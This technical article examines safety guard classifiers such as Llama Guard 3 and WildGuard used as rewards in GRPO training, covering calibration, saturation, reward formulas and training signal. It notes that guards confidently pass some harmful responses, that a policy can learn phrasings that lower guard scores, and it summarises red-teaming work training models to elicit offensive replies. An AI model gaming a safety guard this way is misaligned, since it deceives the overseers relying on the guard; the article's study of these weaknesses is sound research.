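Llama Guard 3 made 33 confident errors on about 1,300 responses, an accuracy of 97.5%, but it confidently passed one in nine of the harmful responses. Its accuracy was still high because most of the responses were harmless and easy to recognize. Jev's expected calibration error was less than a third of Llama Guard 3's, but Jev confidently passed one more harmful response, so better average calibration didn't mean fewer misses. Setting aside 30% of the responses instead of 19.4% lowered Llama Guard 3's confident misses to 20.

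The guards' misses also overlap. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 cases that Jev missed, but would have missed about three if their errors were independent. WildGuard missed 16 of the 30. Adding a second guard therefore removes fewer of these errors than one would expect from the individual miss rates.

### Blank inputs

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on nearly empty messages. When the user's message was a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 0.905. When the message was only the word "unsafe", that probability fell to 0.531. For the first Llama Guard, it fell from 0.755 to 0.182, which changed the verdict to "unsafe". A message with no harmful content can thus change the score substantially just by containing a word that the guard associates with the label.

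In a second test the response was a single space, and the user's message came from 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts.

| Guard | Average $p$ after a harmless prompt | Average $p$ after a harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.379 | 0.710 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.370 | 0.785 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.371 | 0.836 |

A blank response is harmless, so $p$ should be near zero in every cell. But the guards were partly scoring the prompt, even though they were instructed to score the response.

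The prompt's effect on the unsafe probability matters less in GRPO than in filtering, because all the responses in a GRPO group follow the same prompt. If the prompt adds the same amount to every response's log-odds, their order stays the same. But the prompt can push all their probabilities towards $p = 1$, where differences in log-odds barely change the probability.

### Saturation

The formula that turns log-odds $z$ into a probability flattens out at both ends:

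| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9975 | 0.9997 | 0.99995 |

Increasing the log-odds of $p$ from 0 to 2 raises $p$ by 0.381, but increasing them from 6 to 8 raises it by only 0.002. The slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. It is also small when $p$ is near 0, for responses that the guard classifies as safe. A guard whose scores mostly lie in these flat regions is *saturated*.

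Guards tend to saturate because of the training loss above. If a guard can separate the safe and unsafe examples in its training data, it can always lower the loss by making the log-odds more extreme, since $-\log p$ keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. Jiang and colleagues describe the probabilities of ordinary safety classifiers as sharply peaked and therefore poorly suited to training.

Saturation and miscalibration are separate faults. A guard that gives $p = 0.9997$ and is right 9,997 times in 10,000 is saturated but perfectly calibrated. A guard whose probabilities always stay between 0.3 and 0.7 can be badly calibrated.

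Rounding makes saturation worse. Just below 1, neighbouring values in the bfloat16 format are about 0.004 apart, so if the code computes $p$ in that format, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 whenever the log-odds are above about 6.2. Converting the two logits to 32-bit numbers before normalizing them prevents this.

### Temperature scaling and other corrections

*Temperature scaling*, the usual remedy for overconfidence, divides the log-odds by a temperature $T$, as ShieldGemma's formula does, and sets $T$ from labelled examples that the guard has not trained on. With $y = 1$ for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the best $T$ minimizes

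$$-\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(z_i/T) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_i/T)\big) \Big]$$

For example, suppose a guard gives 200 verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.99, and 180 of them (90%) are correct. A confidence of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6 in favor of the verdict, and 0.90 to log-odds of 2.2. The best temperature is therefore 4.6 / 2.2, or about 2.1, which lowers every confidence from 0.99 to 0.90.

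A single temperature can't calibrate all of a guard's verdicts if some are more overconfident than others. If the guard also gives verdicts with a confidence of 0.90 that are right 90% of the time, dividing their logits by 2.1 lowers their confidence to 0.74 and makes them underconfident. Temperature scaling doesn't correct missed harmful responses either, since a harmful response with $p = 0.02$ moves to about 0.14, which is still well below 0.5.

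Liu and colleagues compared temperature scaling with two corrections that need no labels. *Contextual calibration* divides the guard's probabilities by those it gives to a blank input and normalizes the result. *Batch calibration* does the same with the guard's average probabilities over a batch of real examples. The table gives the average ECE over the four response datasets, with the temperature fitted on XSTest.

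| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.232 | 0.205 | 0.302 | 0.236 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 | 0.237 |
| Aegis, defensive | 0.261 | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.233 |
| Aegis, permissive | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.221 |
| HarmBench, Llama | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.384 | 0.276 |
| HarmBench, Mistral | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.265 | 0.190 |
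| MD-Judge | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 | 0.146 |
| WildGuard | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.186 |

Temperature scaling slightly reduced calibration error for eight of the nine guards and increased it for the best-calibrated one. Every guard's error was still above 0.14 afterward.

Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered the error for five of the six guards they tested on prompts, but raised it for seven of the nine they tested on responses. The size of the correction explains some of the increase on responses. When both the prompt and the response are blank, Llama Guard 3 gives "unsafe" a probability of only 0.012. Contextual calibration divides by this small number, which raises the other unsafe probabilities steeply, so that $p = 0.05$ becomes 0.81.

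Batch calibration has a different weakness that would be serious in training. It treats the average score in the batch as the guard's bias. As the policy becomes safer, the average $p$ falls, and the correction raises every score. The same response could then receive a lower reward late in training than at the start.

The examples used to fit a temperature matter as much as the calibration method. On the WildGuardTest responses, Llama Guard 3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.111 before temperature scaling. A temperature fitted on XSTest raised the error to 0.130, while one fitted on 100 examples from the matching training set lowered it to 0.086.

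### Testing whether scores follow severity

These corrections add no information about severity, since they only adjust probabilities to match how often a label occurs. Jiang and colleagues tested severity more directly, using pairs in which one item should get a higher safety score than the other. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In two of the three sets of pairs, the rules vary and the conversation stays the same. Building these pairs took five steps for each category, such as violence.

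1. A language model listed subcategories, such as severed body parts.
2. A language model ordered them by severity, by repeatedly picking the worst one left.
3. A language model wrote a series of guidelines. The first banned only the worst subcategory, the next banned the worst two, and so on.
4. A safety classifier applied the guidelines to conversations that broke the standard rule. The team kept a strict and a lenient guideline as a pair only if the strict one also flagged nearly everything that the lenient one flagged.
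5. Each test item combined one conversation with both guidelines. The correct answer was to score the conversation as safer under the lenient one.

The filter in step 4 required 95% confidence that the strict guideline would flag more than 95% of what the lenient one flagged. If the lenient guideline flagged 100 conversations, for example, the strict one had to flag at least 99 of them. Even so, when two of the researchers checked by hand 100 pairs that had passed the filter, only 85% had the intended order.

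The remaining set came from Safe-RLHF, in which people compared two responses to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues kept the pairs where the preferred response was the safer one.

| Model | BeaverTails-Aug (varied rules) | Safe-RLHF (two responses) | WildGuardMix-Aug (varied rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.651 | 0.594 | 0.532 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.640 | 0.590 | 0.580 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.605 | 0.642 | 0.598 |
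| CSRM | 0.782 | 0.763 | 0.648 |

Llama Guard 3 did better than chance on all three sets, but only barely on the last. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model not trained as a guard, beat it on two of the three.

Results on the first and third sets need caution because the team made these sets with its own augmentation method. CSRM was trained on pairs made the same way, which partly explains its lead there, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the lead would carry over to pairs made differently. These sets also measure whether a guard reacts when the rules get stricter, which is only part of judging severity. Safe-RLHF is closer to how a reward is used, because training compares different responses to one prompt. Llama Guard 3 ordered 59.4% of those pairs correctly, so a reward based on its score would favour the more harmful response in about two pairs in five.

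### Calibration when the policy changes

A guard's calibration depends on the responses it is measured on, and training changes the responses. Suppose a guard can't distinguish ordinary stories from stories that contain usable instructions for a crime, and gives both $p = 0.05$. At the start of training, 95 of every 100 such stories are ordinary, so 0.05 is correct. The policy then learns that stories earn high rewards even when the user wanted the instructions, and the harmful share rises to 30 of every 100. The guard still gives these stories 0.05, and its ECE on the original dataset is the same as before, because the guard itself hasn't changed.

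The calibration study by Liu and colleagues contains some evidence that a guard's calibration depends heavily on which model wrote the responses. On jailbreak responses, Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.171 for those from Qwen and 0.365 for those from Koala. The subsets held only 33 to 69 responses each, so some of the spread is noise. Most guards had an ECE of exactly zero on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because those models had refused.

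That last result shows how the ECE can mislead during training. As a policy learns to refuse, more of its responses become easy to judge, so the ECE falls whatever happens to the harmful responses that remain. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs with WildGuard as the reward, WildGuard confidently passed 3.1% of the responses that Qwen3Guard judged harmful in the first 50 steps and 55.2% in the second half of training. Most of that rise occurred because the policy stopped producing the harmful responses that WildGuard could catch.

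A developer can check for this by labelling samples from the current policy at several points in the run. Random samples are inefficient because, if 1% of responses are confident misses, 200 random responses will contain only about two. Lee and colleagues instead drew 60 of the 200 responses for their human audit from those that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of the 60, so counting every disagreement as a miss would have greatly overstated the number of misses. Sampling this way is also less likely to find harm that neither model flags.

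## Formulas that turn the probability into a reward

A developer must choose a formula to turn the guard's probability $p$ into a reward. The usual formulas never give a response with a higher $p$ a larger reward than one with a lower $p$. They differ in the size of the gap between the two rewards, and GRPO uses only that gap.

We can compare the formulas by how fast the reward changes with the guard's log-odds, $z = \log(p/(1-p))$, which don't flatten out as $p$ does near 0 and 1. Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, the slope of any reward with respect to $z$ is its derivative with respect to $p$ multiplied by $p(1-p)$. For $\log(1-p)$, that derivative is $-1/(1-p)$, so the slope is $-p$.

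| Reward | Range | Slope in log-odds | Where it separates responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if $p < 0.5$, else 0 | 0 or 1 | 0, with a jump at the cut | only across the cut |
| $1-p$ | 0 to 1 | $-p(1-p)$ | in the middle, most at $p = 0.5$ |
| $\log(1-p)$ | $-\infty$ to 0 | $-p$ | on the unsafe side |
| $-\log p$ | 0 to $\infty$ | $-(1-p)$ | on the safe side |
| $\log((1-p)/p)$ | $-\infty$ to $\infty$ | $-1$ | equally everywhere |
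| $-\max(0,\, p-t)$ | $-(1-t)$ to 0 | 0 below $t$, then $-p(1-p)$ | above $t$, less and less towards $p = 1$ |
| $\log((1-p)/p)$, clipped to $\pm c$ | $-c$ to $c$ | $-1$ inside the bounds, 0 outside | between the bounds |

The first row is the verdict reward, which gives the same number to all responses on the same side of the threshold. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that when a whole group falls on one side, the reward gives GRPO no difference in safety to learn from.

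If the guard is well calibrated, the reward $1-p$ is the probability that the response is safe. Its average over many responses then matches the average reward from a perfect labeller who gives 1 to safe responses and 0 to unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues used this reward for harmful prompts. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also does so, using Llama Guard 3 in a GRPO run that it compares with its method of training reasoning models on their own filtered refusals.

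The two logarithmic rewards, $-\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$, are most sensitive to the log-odds at opposite ends of the probability range. At $p = 0.01$, a small change in the log-odds changes $-\log p$ by 99 times as much as $\log(1-p)$, and at $p = 0.99$ the ratio is reversed. Adding the two rewards gives the *safe-side log-odds*, $\log((1-p)/p)$, which is the log-odds with the sign flipped so that safer responses score higher.

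To get log-odds, the code must subtract one raw score from the other, because a single score means little by itself. In the earlier example, a reward equal to the "safe" score alone would be 12.0 for one pair of scores and 1.0 for the other, although both pairs give the same $p$. Some papers describe a reward as the guard's "logits", including *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses IBM's Granite Guardian. The word can mean a single score or the difference between two.

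### Eight responses in one group

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a harmful prompt, and the guard gives them unsafe probabilities from 0.001 to 0.97. The table shows each response's GRPO advantage under five of the formulas.

| $p$ | Label, cut at 0.5 | $1-p$ | $\log(1-p)$ | $-\log p$ | Safe-side log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.58 | +0.66 | +0.51 | +1.33 | +1.15 |
| 0.002 | +0.58 | +0.66 | +0.51 | +1.05 | +0.95 |
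| 0.004 | +0.58 | +0.65 | +0.51 | +0.77 | +0.74 |
| 0.01 | +0.58 | +0.64 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.47 |
| 0.03 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.49 | −0.04 | +0.13 |
| 0.20 | +0.58 | +0.08 | +0.32 | −0.81 | −0.49 |
| 0.60 | −1.73 | −1.09 | −0.29 | −1.26 | −1.02 |
| 0.97 | −1.73 | −2.18 | −2.56 | −1.45 | −1.93 |

(These figures divide by eight when averaging the squared deviations. PyTorch's default divides by seven, which shrinks every entry by about 6.5% and changes nothing else.)

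With the label as the reward, the update pushes the last two responses down equally hard, although the guard's probability is near 0.5 for one and near 1 for the other. With $1-p$, the update pushes the last response down twice as hard as the one before it, and the five safest responses still get almost the same advantage, between 0.58 and 0.66.

With $\log(1-p)$, most of the downward push falls on the worst response. The response at $p = 0.60$ gets an advantage of only −0.29, about a ninth as large, even though the guard would label it unsafe. If the worst response's $p$ were 0.9997 instead of 0.97, its reward would fall from −3.5 to −8.1 and pull the group's mean down to −1.16. The response at 0.60, with a reward of −0.92, would then be above the mean, with an advantage of +0.09. The update would make a probably unsafe response more likely because another response in its group was much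 worse.

Safe-side log-odds have the opposite problem, because much of the signal separates responses that the guard already considers safe. The first response gets +1.15 and the fifth gets +0.13. The effect is stronger with $-\log p$. The gap between $p = 0.001$ and $p = 0.002$ is 0.28, wider than the 0.19 gap between 0.60 and 0.97, and the response at 0.03 gets a slightly negative advantage.

That extra separation is useful only if differences between the guard's tiny probabilities reflect real differences in how likely a response is to be harmful, which is hard to check. If the probabilities were exactly right, 1,000 responses at $p = 0.001$ would contain about one harmful response and 1,000 at $p = 0.002$ about two, so a developer would have to label many thousands of responses to tell the levels apart. Without such a check, the differences could come from wording, length or anything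 else that shifts the guard's scores, and the policy would then learn to write in whatever way lowers those scores.

The formula determines whether the response at $p = 0.20$ becomes more or less likely. The label, $1-p$ and $\log(1-p)$ all make it more likely, the label most strongly. The other two formulas make it less likely. All five columns use the same guard and the same responses in the same order.

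### Logarithmic rewards before guard models

Logarithms of a classifier's probability were used as rewards before Llama Guard existed, at first to elicit harmful output rather than prevent it. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) trained a language model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. A classifier estimated the probability $r$ that a reply was offensive, and the reward was $-\log(1-r)$, which is the $\log(1-p)$ reward with its sign reversed. Raising $r$ from 0.90 to 0.99 doubled the reward from 2.3 to 4.6, whereas using $r$ itself as the reward would have raised it by only a tenth. Any output without a question mark received −3, roughly the negative of the reward at $r = 0.95$.

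In the run with the weakest KL penalty, the trained model's questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for an untrained model's questions. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The weak penalty may have contributed to this loss of variety, alongside the logarithm. A policy trained for safety can similarly converge on a single phrasing that the guard scores as very safe.

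*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the idea with the much smaller GPT-2 Large and multiplied the reward by three: $-3\log(1-r)$. In its best run, 69% of replies were offensive, up from 42% for the same model before reinforcement learning. The study used PPO, where tripling the rewards has the same effect as cutting the weight of the KL penalty to a third if the code doesn't normalize the rewards. In GRPO, the multiplier would have no effect.

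The argument for logarithms in safety training is that improvements should count for less once a response is good enough. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) starts from ordinary reward models, which are fitted to human comparisons and value each step on the log-odds scale equally. It defines the utility of a response as the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. For a reward $r$ on the log-odds scale, this is

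$$u = \log \sigma(r)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. If $r$ is a guard's safe-side log-odds, $\sigma(r)$ equals $1-p$, and the utility is $\log(1-p)$. Raising the safe-side log-odds from −3 to −1 then increases the reward by 1.74, while raising them from 5 to 7 increases it by 0.006.

Reward models fitted to pairs need one more step, because only the differences between their scores are meaningful. The paper subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt before it applies the formula: $u = \log \sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$. A guard's log-odds already have a meaningful zero, at $p = 0.5$, so a developer can skip this step. Including it would shift the region where the reward separates responses. With a reference at $p = 0.03$, the slope for a response that is also at $p = 0.03$ would be 0.5 instead of 0.03. The reward would level off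 only for responses clearly safer than the reference.

### Penalties above a threshold and clipped rewards

Some developers may want no pressure on responses that the guard considers safe. They can use a penalty that starts at a threshold $t$, so that the reward is zero up to $t$ and then falls in proportion to either $p$ or the log-odds. Clipping the log-odds that a response is safe is a milder change, because it only removes differences at the far ends. The table applies all three formulas to the same eight responses, with the threshold at 0.5 and the clip at ±4, which corresponds to $p$ between 0.018 and 0.982.

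| $p$ | Penalty on $p$ above 0.5 | Penalty on log-odds above 0 | Safe-side log-odds clipped to ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 (four responses) | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.72 |
| 0.03 | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.52 |
| 0.20 | +0.46 | +0.43 | −0.28 |
| 0.60 | −0.19 | +0.07 | −0.97 |
| 0.97 | −2.59 | −2.63 | −2.15 |

The update can encourage a response even when its probability is above the threshold. With the penalty on log-odds, the response at 0.60 has a reward of −0.41, but the group's mean is −0.49, so its advantage is slightly positive. This happens because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group, and the largest penalty sets the scale for that comparison.

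Clipping the safe-side log-odds works better here. It gives the four safest responses equal rewards, so the policy gains nothing by moving from $p = 0.01$ to $p = 0.001$, and it preserves the order and spacing of the responses in the middle. Clipping also fixes the problem with $\log(1-p)$. If the reward stops falling at $p = 0.95$, the response at 0.60 gets an advantage of −0.40 whether the worst response has $p = 0.97$ or 0.9997. However, all responses beyond the same bound get equal rewards, even when they make up the whole group.

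A bound also prevents numerical errors. If $p$ rounds to exactly 1, $\log(1-p)$ is minus infinity, so the group's mean is too, and none of the eight advantages is a valid number. Computing the reward from the log-odds $z$ as $-\log(1+e^z)$ is an alternative that never takes the logarithm of a rounded zero.

A reward can also use different formulas for different ranges of $p$. In one of their conditions, Lee and colleagues used $1-p$ only where Jev's confidence was at least 0.93. Responses with $p$ between 0.07 and 0.93 went to a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and earned 1 if it passed them and 0 if it flagged them. In the group of eight, the responses at 0.20 and 0.60 would go to the second judge. If it passed the response at 0.20, that response would get the highest reward in the group, 1 against 0.999 for the next highest. If it flagged the response at 0.60, that response would get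 the lowest, 0 against 0.03 for the next lowest. This is the only reward in this section that can reverse the guard's order. The reversal is intended, since the second judge is there to correct the first, but it can give the largest reward in the group to a response that the first judge was unsure about.

The Qwen team's hybrid reward is a helpfulness model's rating of the response, capped at −10 if the guard finds the response unsafe and at −5 if it is a refusal. A response rated 3 gets −10 if it is unsafe, −5 if it is a refusal and 3 otherwise. An unsafe response rated −12 gets −12, since that is already below the cap.

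### What a temperature changes

Temperature scaling has no effect if the reward is the safe-side log-odds, because GRPO cancels the division by $T$ exactly:

$$A_i = \frac{-z_i/T - \mathrm{mean}(-z/T)}{\mathrm{std}(-z/T)} = \frac{-z_i - \mathrm{mean}(-z)}{\mathrm{std}(-z)}$$

In the group of eight, the first response has safe-side log-odds of 6.91, and the group has a mean of 3.03 and a standard deviation of 3.37. Setting $T = 2$ halves all three, to 3.45, 1.51 and 1.68, so the advantage is 1.15 either way. Calibrating a guard with a temperature therefore doesn't change training on its log-odds. Subtracting a threshold from the log-odds also leaves the advantage unchanged, unless the formula does something else at the threshold, such as clipping.

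With $1-p$ the temperature matters, because it scales the log-odds before the sigmoid curve turns them into a probability. At $T = 2$, the eight probabilities become 0.031, 0.043, 0.060, 0.091, 0.150, 0.333, 0.551 and 0.850. The advantage of the safest response rises from +0.66 to +0.84, while the advantage of the least safe barely changes, from −2.18 to −2.11. The response that started at $p = 0.20$ goes from +0.08 to −0.25, so the update makes it less likely instead of more likely.

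As $T$ grows, all the log-odds shrink towards zero, where the sigmoid curve is nearly straight, and the advantages from $1-p$ approach those from the safe-side log-odds. As $T$ approaches zero, every probability goes to 0 or 1, and the advantages approach those from the label with a cut at 0.5. Under GRPO, the verdict, probability and log-odds rewards are therefore three points on one temperature scale. Most guards are overconfident and need a $T$ above 1, so calibrating them moves $1-p$ towards the log-odds reward and puts more of the signal on responses that are already safe. The reward $\log(1-p)$ also approaches the log-odds reward as $T$ grows, but as $T$ falls it approaches the penalty on log-odds above zero.

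The temperature doesn't cancel in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages keep the factor $1/T$, so doubling the temperature halves them. Adding a second reward also prevents the cancellation. *ThinkSafe* combines the guard's score with a format reward of 1 if the response marks its reasoning correctly and 0 if it doesn't. One point for format is small next to log-odds that range from −3.5 to 6.9, but at $T = 10$ it would count for about as much as the whole range of safety scores.

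Jiang and colleagues trained with REINFORCE++, which subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing over the whole batch. With this method, dividing a log-odds reward by $T$ would make the penalty $T$ times as large relative to the reward. GRPO avoids this effect because it keeps the penalty outside the normalization. Jiang and colleagues' reward multiplies the safety score by a helpfulness score, so rescaling the safety model's log-odds, as a temperature does, changes the balance between the two. They deliberately varied this scaling under a rule set for an Arab publisher to produce a range of trade-offs, not to correct the log-odds.

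### Values for labels with three levels

A reward based on Qwen3Guard must assign a value to the guard's middle level, "Controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses a strict reading in its simplest reward, which gives a response 1 only if the guard labels both its reasoning and its final answer "Safe", and 0 otherwise. A loose reading gives controversial responses 1 as well, and a graded reward gives them a value in between, such as 0.5.

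In the team's own tests on seven sets of responses, the 8-billion-parameter guard scored higher with the strict reading on five, usually by less than two points of F1. The exception was Safe-RLHF, where the strict reading scored 70.5 and the loose one 64.2. The gaps were wider on prompts. The strict reading scored 91.4 on the Aegis test set and the loose one 76.0, while on OpenAI's moderation set the loose reading was better, with 81.3 against 68.8. A reward scores responses, so the choice matters less for overall accuracy than it would in a filter on user messages. The choice has a much larger effect on the training signal than on accuracy. The table uses an example group of four safe, two controversial and two unsafe responses.

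| Label | Strict (controversial = 0) | Graded (0.5) | Loose (controversial = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| Controversial | −1.00 | −0.30 | +0.58 |
| Unsafe | −1.00 | −1.51 | −1.73 |

Under the strict reading, the policy learns to avoid controversial responses as firmly as unsafe ones, and under the loose one it learns to produce them as readily as safe ones. With a graded value, the direction depends on the rest of the group. For a controversial value $v$, with $S$ safe and $U$ unsafe responses in the group, a controversial response gets an advantage of zero when

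$$v = \frac{S}{S+U}$$

The number of controversial responses drops out. In the table, $S/(S+U)$ is two thirds, so a value of 0.5 gives controversial responses a negative advantage. With one safe and five unsafe responses, the ratio would be one sixth, and 0.5 would give them a positive advantage. Early in training, when most responses to a harmful prompt are unsafe, a value of 0.5 rewards the policy for moving from unsafe to controversial. Later, when most are safe, it rewards moving from controversial to safe. The strict and loose readings can't do this, because they always give controversial responses the same reward as either safe or unsafe ones.

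A developer can also use the guard's probabilities for the three labels instead of the label it writes, and take the expected value:

$$r = P(\text{Safe}) + v\,P(\text{Controversial})$$

If the guard model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to safe, controversial and unsafe, and a controversial verdict is worth $v = 0.5$, the reward is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. The strict reading counts controversial as unsafe and gives 0.5, while the loose reading counts it as safe and gives 0.9. At $v = 0.5$, the graded reward is the average of the two. Lee and colleagues score helpfulness in the same way. A judge grades each response from 0 to 4, and the reward uses the expected grade divided by four.

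The value $v$ sets how much to discourage borderline content, and the guard's output doesn't support any particular number. The "controversial" label marks disputed cases, so $v = 0.5$ doesn't mean that a disputed response is half as harmful as an unsafe one. Lee and colleagues faced the same choice when they measured their trained policies with Qwen3Guard, and they counted controversial responses as safe so that their figures included only clear harm. Measuring a policy trained with the strict reward in this way would ignore the borderline responses that the reward had penalized.

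## How much training signal sparse and dense rewards give

A verdict reward is *sparse* because it separates two responses only when the guard puts them on different sides of the threshold. A probability reward is *dense* because it can take any value between 0 and 1. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so the training signal depends first on how often those rewards differ.

### How often a group carries no signal

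Suppose the guard would label a share $q$ of the policy's responses to some prompt unsafe. Eight independent samples all get "unsafe" with probability $q^8$ and all get "safe" with probability $(1-q)^8$, so the chance of a zero-signal group is

$$P_0(q) = q^8 + (1-q)^8$$

| Unsafe rate $q$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a zero-signal group | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

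Lee and colleagues counted these groups in their training runs. The table gives the share of harmful-prompt groups whose eight rewards were identical, over all 300 steps and for two random seeds.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's verdict | 92% / 92% | not run |
| GPT-4o mini's verdict | 88% / 87% | 85% / 86% |
| Jev's probability | 75% / 70% | 40% / 40% |
| WildGuard's probability | 72% / 74% | not run |

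The 92% matches the formula at $q = 0.01$, but the policy was much less safe than that. In the second half of the first run with Jev's verdict, Qwen3Guard classified 16.5% of responses to harmful prompts as harmful. If every prompt had an unsafe rate of 0.165, only 24% of groups would carry no signal.

Much of the gap arises because unsafe responses are concentrated in a few prompts. For example, if the policy answers 84 of 100 prompts safely every time, 8 unsafely every time, and 8 unsafely half the time, 12% of its responses are unsafe, yet about 92 of the 100 groups are uniform and give no signal. Because $P_0(q)$ is convex, an uneven spread across prompts raises the share of zero-signal groups for a given average unsafe rate.

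The training judge, Jev, also flags fewer responses than the reference judge, Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard judged 16.5% of responses harmful, but Jev confidently passed 3.9 percentage points of these, which earned the full reward. Responses with $p$ between 0.07 and 0.5, where Jev's verdict was uncertain but closer to safe, also earned the full reward. Subtracting only the confident passes leaves 12.6%, and the formula then gives 34% if the harm is spread evenly.

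Ties are more surprising under the probability reward, because different texts should rarely get exactly the same score. In these cases the eight responses are probably identical, since Llama may answer many harmful prompts with the same short refusal. For Llama, ties were about as common with WildGuard as with Jev, but they were much rarer when Jev scored Qwen. This suggests that ties depend more on the policy than on the judge, although the Qwen runs used a newer version of Jev. Rounding can also cause ties. If the code computes $1-p$ in bfloat16, every response with $p$ below about 0.002 gets a reward of exactly 1.

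### Advantages under a verdict reward

In a group with both labels, the advantages depend only on how many responses are unsafe. Let safe responses earn 1 and unsafe ones 0, and let $q$ now be the unsafe share in the group itself. The mean reward is $1-q$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so

$$A_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}, \qquad A_{\text{unsafe}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives these two values for any reward of 0 or 1.

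| Unsafe responses out of 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each safe response | +0.38 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Advantage of each unsafe response | −2.65 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The update gives more weight to each response with the rarer label. When one response in eight is unsafe, the update penalizes it seven times as strongly as it reinforces each of the others. When only one in eight is safe, the update strongly reinforces that response and barely penalizes the rest, which is useful early in training, when the model may refuse only rarely and by chance.

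Normalizing rewards within each group also lets a single labelling error have a large effect on training. If all eight responses are harmful and the guard labels one of them safe, that response gets +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, and the policy learns to write more like it. If the guard wrongly flags one harmless response and the other seven are ordinary refusals, the flagged response gets −2.65.

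The same formulas give the strength of the whole group's training signal. *MulFeRL* (2026) shows that the reward gradient of a mixed group is the average gradient of the successes minus the average gradient of the failures, multiplied by a positive factor. That factor is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.33 when one response in eight is unsafe and 0.50 when four are. Without division by the standard deviation, it would be $q(1-q)$, or 0.11 and 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore narrows the relative gap between lopsided and balanced groups.

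*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the objective this procedure optimizes when groups are very large. If $s$ is the probability of a safe verdict, GRPO raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$ instead of $s$. Moving from 98% to 99% safe adds 0.083 to this quantity, while moving from 50% to 51% adds 0.020, so in principle the first gain counts about four times as much. With eight samples per group, much of that extra weight disappears, because 85% of the groups at $s = 0.98$ have no unsafe response and contribute nothing.

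Mroueh also follows the safe rate over repeated rounds of training. With the KL weight $\beta$ and a small smoothing constant $\varepsilon$, his result can be written in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{s_n}{1-s_n} = \log\frac{s_{\text{ref}}}{1-s_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{s_{n-1}(1-s_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}$$

Each round starts from the reference policy's log-odds and adds a bonus that grows as the previous round's success rate approaches 0 or 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that is safe 80% of the time, the safe rate rises to 98.0% after one round and 99.98% after two. Real training is slower. The derivation assumes that the success rate is known exactly, that the policy can represent any distribution over text, that each round reaches its optimum, and that the reference policy sometimes succeeds. "Success" means that the guard outputs "safe", so training also amplifies the unsafe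 responses that the guard misses.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Lee and colleagues describe the signals from binary rewards as sparse and large. In the first 50 training steps on Llama, the rewards in a signal-carrying group had a standard deviation of about 0.41 under the verdict rewards and 0.06 under the probability reward.

The sparseness is real, but the size difference doesn't affect the policy's training in the paper's setup, which normalizes rewards within each group. After normalization, the squared advantages of eight responses add up to eight, whatever the rewards were. The paper's description would fit Dr. GRPO, where the verdict reward's signal would be about seven times as large.

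When the reward was Jev's verdict, 8% of the harmful-prompt groups supplied a reward gradient, compared with 25% to 30% when the reward was Jev's probability. The KL penalty acts on every group in both cases, so at the same $\beta$ it is stronger relative to the verdict reward.

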